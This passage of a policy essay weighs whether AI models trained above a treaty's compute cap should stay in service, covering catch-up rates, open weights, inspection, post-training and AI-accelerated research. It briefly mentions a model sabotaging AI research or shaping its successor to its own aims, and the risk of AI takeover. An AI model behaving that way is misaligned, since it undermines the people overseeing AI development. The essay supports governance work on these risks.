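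This answer depends on methods continuing to change. MIRI accepts that if a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data, researchers might be able to reliably predict what a given amount of compute would produce. The ban on the start-up's model would then be harder to justify, and the parties would have a good case for raising the limit.

### How long the old models would stay ahead

The calculation that gave Grok 4 a lead of 5.7 years works for any old model. Let *G* be the old model's training compute divided by the cap, and let *e* be the factor by which methods improve each year (not the mathematical constant 2.718). The catch-up time in years is then:

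*t* = ln(*G*) ÷ ln(*e*)

For a model trained with 100 times the permitted compute, ln(*G*) is 4.61. If *e* is 3, the wait is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years. If *e* is 10, it is 4.61 ÷ 2.30, or 2 years.

Estimates of *e* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by tracking the falling prices of open models and allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher figure, several-fold and "possibly even ten times or more". It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

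The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI benchmarks, the post finds the models that reached that score with the least compute yet and measures how quickly that minimum fell. The estimate is a weighted average of the results, with weights the author chose subjectively. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought that 60-fold was too high and threefold too low.

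| Yearly improvement (*e*) | Basis | Catch-up with DeepSeek-R1 (*G* = 4) | Catch-up with a model at *G* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's "possibly" | 7 months | 2 years |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average | 4 months | 1.1 years |

The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's eight-month figure comes from pre-training, so it leaves out gains from post-training and from distillation (training one model on another's answers). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and the MIRI post instead look for models that match earlier ones on benchmarks using less compute, whatever the reason. A capped developer could use all of these methods, so the broader measure is closer to what a drafter needs, though developers who tune their models to the benchmarks will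 inflate it. The catch-up time also depends partly on the drafter's choice, because if the strongest old models stay in use, capped developers can distill them and will probably catch up sooner.

The estimates in the table may all overstate catch-up, however, because they come from years when developers were also using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Two of them account for 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from the same few ideas producing larger gains as training runs grew, rather than from new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications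 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

A cap would stop that growth for new models. In an extreme case where only the remaining 12% of a threefold yearly gain survived, *e* would be 3 to the power 0.12, or about 1.14, and catching up with a model at *G* = 100 would take 35 years. The actual time is probably much shorter, since this calculation leaves out post-training, distillation and any new discovery. My working estimate is one to four years while research continues freely, with a real chance that it takes considerably longer.

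### Why MIRI also restricts research

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for restricting research into better training algorithms, the first being that these algorithms steadily improve. Their draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, then after four years a fifth of one H100, which a good gaming computer can match, could achieve as much in the same time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

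Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Regulators might get little warning of another jump. A completely different approach to AI might also need so little compute that the cap would hardly affect it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that governments will find algorithmic research harder to monitor and prevent than access to compute, so any compute that escapes the controls will become more potent over time. To verify a ban on such research, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands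 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher was less confident in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, and called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

If the restriction worked perfectly, *e* would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and no capped model would catch up with the old models for as long as the treaty lasted. So a drafter who counts on a research ban to keep the cap effective can't also defend leaving the old models in place by saying that their lead will soon disappear.

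### Weights that nobody can recall

No authority has a list of who has downloaded a model's published weights, and Scher and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to stop people from using these models. The monitoring in their draft wouldn't reveal such use either. For example, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model would fit in an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

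A ban could still reduce use. Most people reach open models through a website or a cloud provider, and governments can order companies to stop hosting a model or offering it for download. But they could not remove private copies, which a careful criminal would use. Withdrawing open models would therefore mostly affect people who obey the law, and would do less to prevent the misuse that might justify the ban.

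Scher and colleagues think that governments can at least prevent large changes to open models, and they set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. I find this only partly convincing because, by their own figures, a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that cap in 73 days, compared with two years for the main cap.

None of this applies directly to closed models. Claude Opus 4, for example, runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so a government could order them to switch it off and could check fairly easily that the public service had stopped. A treaty could therefore let open models stay because nobody can remove them, and still require closed ones to be withdrawn.

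An indirect argument for treating open and closed models alike is that withdrawing only closed models would penalise developers who had kept control of their weights. It would also encourage developers to publish their weights before the cut-off date, and published weights can't be recalled. This is a serious drawback, but drafters could address it by setting the cut-off date in the past or by allowing penalties for publication during the negotiations. It doesn't justify leaving a dangerous closed model in service.

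### What withdrawal would cost

OpenAI in effect tested withdrawing an existing model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its manner and described the change as a bereavement. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI did not restore it.

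The episode shows that users can force a company to reverse a withdrawal, and that they resist less when they have time to switch. But it is a poor guide to how much disruption a treaty would cause, because GPT-4o's users were losing a familiar model and getting a more capable one. If a treaty withdrew every model above 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly everyone who uses a leading model would have to move to a weaker one. Companies that had built products on the old models would have to test those products again and often rebuild them, and for some tasks no permitted model would be good enough.

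The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of this loss. If the best withdrawn model used 100 times the permitted compute, users would lose about two years of progress in capabilities at *e* = 10, or about four years at *e* = 3. The loss would shrink as research improved the capped models, but if the treaty also stopped research, it would last as long as the treaty did.

Governments have withdrawn useful technologies before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led to the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. A market and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but even after a cautious adjustment, Scher finds the AI industry about thirty times larger. Manufacturers also developed substitutes for CFCs, whereas under a cap the best substitute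 for a withdrawn model might be one the treaty forbids anyone to train.

These costs matter especially in a treaty because states have to agree to it. Scher and colleagues say that their more permissive draft is partly an attempt to balance effectiveness against political viability. If a demand to withdraw existing models kept the United States or China from signing, there would be no withdrawal and no cap. But these costs are a reason to leave a model in place only if it poses little danger, which has to be shown separately.

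### What inspectors can check

Training and inference differ visibly in how much data groups of chips send one another. In a large training run, each group processes part of the data, and at every step the groups exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's weights, which takes very fast connections. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to exchange. Scher suggests that inspectors could therefore limit the bandwidth between groups, so that a data centre could keep serving an old model but would be very inefficient at training a new one.

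It is much harder to tell what an old model is doing. A data centre performs the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is drafting a contract or planning an attack, so an inspector would have to examine the content of the work, much of it confidential. Companies already screen for dangerous requests, but not always well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company failed to notice, and later disclosed, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that do this screening.

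Scher and colleagues are therefore right that inspectors can verify a ban on new training much more easily than a ban on dangerous uses. But this difference may be shrinking. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers between updates to its weights, and most of that work uses the hardware in much the same way as inference. Better methods of training across distant data centres would also make bandwidth limits less effective.

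But this is mainly an argument against placing conditions on how people use old models. Withdrawal would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to establish that a data centre was not running a listed model. Scher describes a method that could help, in which the operator declares each job and inspectors repeat a small sample of the work elsewhere to see whether the results match. If an operator ran a withdrawn model while declaring a permitted one, the results would differ. The method is still at an early stage and wouldn't reach small private clusters, but it could probably catch a company selling access to a withdrawn model on a large scale. Drafters therefore have little reason to leave closed models in place on the grounds that this would be easier to verify than withdrawing them.

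## Check whether existing models can produce the next jump

The case for leaving above-cap models in place depends on their abilities staying roughly where they are. If somebody can turn one into a much more capable AI without a large new training run, a ban on such runs won't achieve its purpose. This objection applies even if today's models are harmless, because it concerns what people could make from them.

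MIRI accepts that governments must also control inference once running a model can cause catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI development. Scher and colleagues worry that automated research would produce more efficient algorithms, which could offset the restrictions on hardware. In August 2025 they judged that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to bring superintelligence substantially closer.

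A developer could get more out of an old model by training it further, using it to teach a new model, building a larger model from its weights, giving it more compute for each answer, or using it for AI research.

### Training an old model further

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much post-training can improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are probably from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 150, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about as large as fourteen months of progress at the frontier.

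Some of those 22 points come from inference, because o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also has difficulty separating the effects of training and inference. On three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before, but developers increased both reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months. Those three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

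So post-training probably doesn't raise every ability equally. That is only mildly reassuring, since much of AI research is writing code and checking whether a score went up.

Older estimates are lower. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model with 14.4% of its original training compute improved its performance by about 2%, though gains were much larger on narrow tasks such as mathematics. This evidence mostly predates long reinforcement-learning runs, so the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 should carry more weight for current models.

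The gains also affect what a cap should count. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic as its chief science officer, considers limits on pre-training loss. Lorica reports the company's concern that such limits would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A compute cap that ignored post-training would create the same incentive, and models already trained above the cap would be the best ones to start from.

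### The limit of 10²³ FLOP

Scher and colleagues would cap further training of old models at 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for new ones. The stricter limit makes sense because old models start from a higher level of capability, thanks to their pre-training. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would also need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

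For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the limit is 0.1% of the original compute. Leading developers rarely publish their post-training budgets, but rough comparisons are possible.

| Post-training run | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10²³ limit |
|---|---|---|
| The run described in *Thomson* | 1.15 × 10²⁰ | About 1/870 |
| DeepSeek-R1, made from DeepSeek-V3 | Roughly 7 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 7 to 10 times |
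| 1% of a 10²⁶ model's pre-training, Heim and Koessler's usual case | 10²⁴ | 10 times |
| 14% of a 10²⁶ model's pre-training, their largest case | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 140 times |
| Grok 4, if half its compute went on reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 times |

The figure for R1 comes from subtracting estimates for V3 (3.0 to 3.3 × 10²⁴) from an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. The figure for Grok 4 is even less certain. It is based on the assumption that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as a chart the company showed at the launch suggested.

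Even so, the limit would clearly rule out post-training on the scale that produces leading reasoning models. It would have stopped DeepSeek from making R1 out of V3, but a hospital could still fine-tune an old model on its own records. Pistillo and Villalobos report that a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new regulated model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would have imposed safety duties, not a ban on training. A treaty with the same threshold would permit post-training runs at least thirty times the size of R1's.

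The limit applies to each run, and the draft doesn't specify whether compute from later runs on the same model is added together. Since the gains accumulate, the limit should cover all the post-training a model receives after the cut-off date. It will probably also need lowering over time, because better methods will get more out of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues present their thresholds as best guesses, and they describe innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to the agreement.

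### New models made from old ones

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer distills an old model into a new one. With a tenfold saving, a new model trained at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and no distillation.

That would still leave it well behind an old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A student can sometimes surpass its teacher, but distillation mostly spreads existing abilities to models that are cheaper to run. It also lets a company run more copies on the same chips, which matters if the copies are doing research. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce a jump beyond the best old model. The tenfold figure is rough, since Pistillo and Villalobos took it from experiments not designed to measure the saving.

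Under the MIRI draft, the student is a new model, and its teacher's training compute doesn't count towards its total. Inspectors would still know about the distillation, because a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to give them access to all the training data. Aguirre's much stricter method adds the teacher's compute to the student's, which would prohibit a student of nearly any model above the cap.

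Developers can also reuse a trained model's weights through model expansion, which means adding parameters and continuing to train the larger version. According to the same estimates, this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. If a model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train from scratch, expanding an old model would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the largest saving. That is 2,400 times the post-training limit, and it would still be 240 times the main cap if the expanded version counted as a new model. Expansion could therefore produce a real jump, but the MIRI draft would prevent it.

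### More compute for each answer

Under a training cap, a company can still let an old model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference has the same effect as a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

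On the first estimate, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could answer some questions as well as a model trained with 10²⁸, more than any training run on public record has used. The computation needed per answer is modest. DeepSeek-V3 needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹³. A thousand times that is 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about four minutes on a single A100 chip at full speed. A millionfold increase would take the chip nearly three days. A company could not afford that for every customer, but it could easily afford it for an important research question.

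These estimates date from early 2025, and today's reasoning models already use much of the extra inference described in them. Developers therefore can't expect another hundredfold gain on top of current performance. The gains also level off eventually, and they are largest where the model or a computer can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger. They note that the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in 2024 may weaken the link between capability and large training runs. Their definition of restricted training methods excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, but their commentary says the research ban would have to cover better inference algorithms. A drafter should resolve this inconsistency by following the commentary, because otherwise companies could openly develop ways of making old models much more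 capable.

### Old models as AI researchers

An old model can help with AI research without being modified. It can propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. Developers could use its discoveries to train a better model within the cap, to post-train an old model more efficiently or to get more out of inference. The evidence on this part of MIRI's condition has changed more since 2025 than the evidence on the other parts.

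The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, AI assistance had raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier one, and other causes had added the remaining 0.2.

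All of these numbers are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

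In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The blogger notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have had only one doubling.

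METR's account leaves some room for this, since METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but a drafter still can't treat the 80% as settled.

The two explanations have different consequences for a treaty. If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, a strict limit on post-training, like the one already in the MIRI draft, would stop developers from repeating it with old models. If AI assistance caused it, the models would go on speeding up research after a ban on large training runs, so the treaty would need to control how companies use them.

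### Whether research can advance without more compute

Faster research at a company with vast computing resources may not mean faster research under a cap. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the cycle into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces a more capable model. The cycle could slow at the second stage if researchers had plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on.

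Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of this view, that extra labour achieves very little without extra compute. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) judges that the drag from algorithms that work best in large training runs is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

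That conclusion applies to a world where training compute stops growing, but MIRI's cap would make the largest training runs at least a hundred times smaller. Techniques can improve efficiency less in smaller runs. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a technique might improve efficiency fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold in one of 10²⁰. Some discoveries made for today's large runs would therefore help less in runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI research would probably advance more slowly under a cap than one would expect from METR's figures.

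Other discoveries need very little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of each year's publicly known methods and public training data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result twelvefold, while better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the MIRI draft's threshold for reporting a run. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could probably make many such data improvements by trial and error.

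Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. Still, an old model could probably make useful progress on data through experiments far too small for any training limit to catch. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would rely on its research ban, whose definition of restricted methods includes selecting and generating training data. But the draft's plan for verifying the ban becomes less reliable as models do more of the research and fewer people need to know about it.

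Whether MIRI's condition has been met depends on what "substantially automate" means. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so existing models have not replaced them. But Scher and colleagues set the condition because faster algorithmic progress could undo hardware limits, which could happen even if people remain in charge. If METR is even roughly right, the best models of late 2026 probably speed up progress enough to meet the condition on this reading. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold also support this conclusion.

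### The sudden fall in pre-training loss

The roughly sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training loss since February 2026 might seem to be further evidence of automated research. Cotra and Denain found the acceleration by plotting the models' scores against their release dates and fitting two straight lines that meet at the break. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

The lines show when the change happened but not why, and several explanations fit. AI systems may have helped to discover better training methods. Or OpenAI may have recovered from a period of poor progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI's human researchers finally solved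 their problems and had plenty of spare compute to apply everything they had learned in the meantime. gw regards this as the default explanation.

The break might also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, though the blog expresses doubt about it, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR published a note on 5 December about why two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, had stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss had not. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

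Even if AI assistance caused the whole acceleration, the figures would not show that old models can produce a jump without new training. Pre-training loss improves only when someone pre-trains a model, and a cap would stop OpenAI from doing that at its present scale. Any efficiency gains would still be usable under the cap. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who thinks that such gains, rather than more compute, account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Treaty drafters therefore need to know how much of the fall in loss came from using compute more efficiently and how much from using more of it, but the published figures don't separate the two.

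### Limiting research use without withdrawing the models

If AI research is the main danger, a treaty can restrict that use and let people keep the models for everything else. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies should wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The wait would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. It would also delay the point when a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to suit its own aims.

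Amodei proposes a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. If the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling at its recent rate of 0.156 a year, it will fall by roughly 0.04 in 90 days and 0.12 in nine months. At the rate before February 2026, those improvements would have taken about 21 months and more than five years. Even a 90-day wait would therefore matter, but a nine-month wait would keep research models much further behind the frontier.

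However, both rules suit a period when companies keep training better models. Under a cap, companies could not train larger models, and the existing ones would keep getting older. Nine months after the cap took effect, the best above-cap model would have passed the waiting period, and companies could use it for AI research indefinitely. A treaty with both a cap and a waiting period would therefore restrict research use only during its first few months, when inspectors were still learning how to enforce it.

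A fixed date would work better. The treaty could ban the use of models in AI research if they finished training after, say, January 2026, and keep that rule until the parties agreed to change it. They would choose the date by deciding which models were too weak to speed up research much. Further training should also count, so a model from 2025 would be banned from AI research if somebody post-trained it in 2027.

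Another approach is to limit the amount of research rather than the models that do it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies should use no more than 15% of their compute for research that improves capabilities. In their example, a company today uses 64% for this research and 19% for serving customers. The limit would cover training, experiments and the inference that supports them, so it would apply to an old model working as a researcher without naming that model. Their rough estimate is that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion by one year, where an intelligence explosion means very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

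Companies would log every job on their chips, including who ran it, when and with which model. They would then sort the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers and human reviewers, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean admit that research on capabilities is hard to define precisely and that they are not very confident in the details.

Because the limit is a percentage, it loosens as a company buys more chips. If the company in their example doubled its total compute every year, 15% of the total would exceed the compute it now uses for research in a little over two years. An absolute limit would be better for a treaty meant to last decades. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's plan.

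The proposal also counts customers' use of a model as research only if the provider feeds the results into its own training or does something similar. If a customer rented an old model to do AI research, the provider's figures would therefore show that use as ordinary business. A treaty should classify work by its purpose, regardless of who does it.

Lifland and colleagues offer a stricter alternative, with minimum shares of perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, which would discourage them from using that share to gain an advantage. They recommend adopting either these minimums or the waiting period, but not both.

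A drafter who accepts MIRI's research ban has in effect set the share for capabilities at zero. The audited logs would still help inspectors detect a model doing banned research, which interviews might miss. Detection is easier because a model would need to run many copies and many experiments to speed up AI research much, and most large groups of chips would be in monitored data centres. A private copy of an open model running on a few chips could still help with research, but far more slowly.

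Inspectors might nevertheless be unable to tell permitted work from banned research. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, if inspectors can't obtain sufficient assurance that chips are not being used for prohibited activities, the operator must turn them off. Scher and colleagues wrote this mainly with illegal training in mind, but the wording also covers prohibited research. So if inspectors could not verify the limits on research use at a data centre, the article would end access to every model running on those chips, including models that had complied with all the rules.

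## Test the objection that existing models become a permanent baseline

Even if today's above-cap models are safe enough to keep, and nobody can turn one into anything much more capable, exempting them could be a mistake. They might become so hard to remove that the world could not realistically return to a lower level of AI capability. Five years into the treaty, evaluators might conclude that one of them is too dangerous after all. By then governments would be used to it, and hospitals, banks and ministries would depend on it. Its owner would have no reason to replace it, because the treaty would forbid anyone to train a larger one.

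This objection combines three claims. The first is that negotiators treat whatever exists when they sign as the acceptable level. The second is that users and companies come to depend on exempt products and resist later cuts. The third is that exempt products stay in service longer than expected because the rules make replacements expensive or illegal. Most of the evidence comes from power plants, chemicals and weapons, where some exemptions are decades old.

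Writing about AI treaties already contains hints of the first claim. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies when the parties to a compute cap should change it, and the changes it considers are raising the cap or ending it. Finke expects people to keep using AI at least as powerful as today's without restriction. Finke also lists an absence of AI-related incidents as a possible reason to raise the cap, but warns that this would be weak evidence. A good safety record among exempt models could therefore become an argument for building stronger ones. Miotti, by contrast, expects the cap to come down over time as methods improve.

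### Power plants that outlived the forecasts

Researchers have measured the effects of exempting existing plants most thoroughly for American coal power. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to create New Source Review, a permit programme for new industrial plants. A large new coal boiler had to remove up to 90% of its sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In practice, its owner had to install a scrubber to clean the exhaust, which cost between $25 million and $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners made a major modification.

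Over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, although Congress had expected the exemption to run out by itself. Lawmakers had assumed that boilers lasted about 30 years, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler*, a working paper by Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022). One senator had predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

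GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a report by Congress's audit office, shows the effect on pollution. In 2010, generating units from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulfur dioxide. Fuel explains part of the gap, since nearly all of the old units' electricity came from coal, which is far dirtier than gas. But even among coal units, only about 26% of the old ones had sulfur dioxide controls, compared with 63% of the newer ones.

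Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why an exemption can lengthen a plant's life. The argument starts with a company deciding whether to buy a new machine. The purchase is worthwhile if the machine's earnings over its working life cover its price:

∫₀ᵀ [*NR* − *C*(*t*)] *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* ≥ *M*

Here *NR* is the machine's yearly revenue before maintenance, *C*(*t*) is the cost of maintaining it at age *t*, *r* is the interest rate, *T* is its working life and *M* is its price. The *e* is the mathematical constant, not the rate of improvement in AI methods. In a competitive market, the owner runs a machine until maintenance uses up all the revenue, so *C*(*T*) = *NR*.

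A rule that applies only to new machines raises *M*. Companies then stop building until revenue per machine rises enough to cover the higher price. Higher revenue also makes it worth maintaining old machines for longer. Suppose a machine's annual maintenance cost rises by $1 million each year. An owner who earns $30 million a year from the machine will scrap it after 30 years. If expensive replacements push revenue up to $40 million, the owner will wait until year 40.

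A training cap would have a more extreme effect, since nobody could legally buy a new model of the same size at any price. Stavins finds these exemptions most troublesome for products that deteriorate slowly and whose technology changes slowly. Model weights don't deteriorate, so they don't incur the rising maintenance costs that eventually lead owners to retire a boiler. How long they stay in service therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the technology changes.

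Measurements support the theory. The published version of the boiler study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), found that the exemption made a boiler 60% less likely to retire in a given year, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. That implies a retirement rate of roughly 1.6% a year instead of 4%. If those rates stayed constant, half of the boilers would retire after 43 years with the exemption, compared with 17 years without it. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The study estimates the resulting sulfur dioxide damage at up to $2.5 billion a year, and it found strong effects even after governments had added many stricter rules.

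Owners could lose the exemption by modifying a plant. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that when the government enforced this condition more strictly, investment fell at the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, with no discernible effect on emissions. If AI companies reacted in the same way to a limit on post-training, they would invest less in their old models, which is what a drafter worried about capability wants. But they might also put off safety repairs, such as training a model to resist a newly discovered attack. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could permit such repairs as an exception.

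### Why owners defend an exemption

In 1998 two senators introduced bills to end the old plants' exemption, and one bill would have given owners ten years to comply. Congress passed neither, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a *Yale Law Journal* article.

Stavins offers an explanation for this kind of resistance. Rules that burden only new plants protect existing companies from competitors, so those companies have a reason to support them. The people who would have built or bought the plants that such rules prevent don't know who they are and can't organise. Existing owners can organise, as California car owners did in the 1960s when they defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to their vehicles.

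A training cap would give AI companies with exempt models even stronger protection. A utility with an old boiler still had to compete with new plants that had scrubbers, but no newcomer could train a model as large as an exempt one. The owners would be few and rich, and their customers would probably side with them. The evidence on customers is thin so far, since the protests over GPT-4o concerned only one company and won the model only a short reprieve.

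Owners can reasonably object that they trained their models lawfully and that changing the rules afterwards seems unfair. But newcomers have an equally reasonable complaint if they face stricter rules than their established rivals. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness doesn't justify exemptions without significant limits, and that such exemptions create bad incentives.

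Despite resistance, Congress created a trading system for sulfur dioxide in 1990 that covered old boilers as well as new ones. Each plant received free permits based on the fuel it had burned between 1985 and 1987, and Bialek and colleagues note that owners kept receiving them even after closing the plant. The permits therefore compensated owners without rewarding them for keeping a boiler running. If a treaty compensates AI companies, it should likewise pay them whether or not they keep their old models in service.

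### Chemicals that nobody had to test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over both new and existing chemicals. Companies had to notify the agency before selling a new chemical. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and Bergeson and Engler (2026) say in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the law did not require the EPA to review them.

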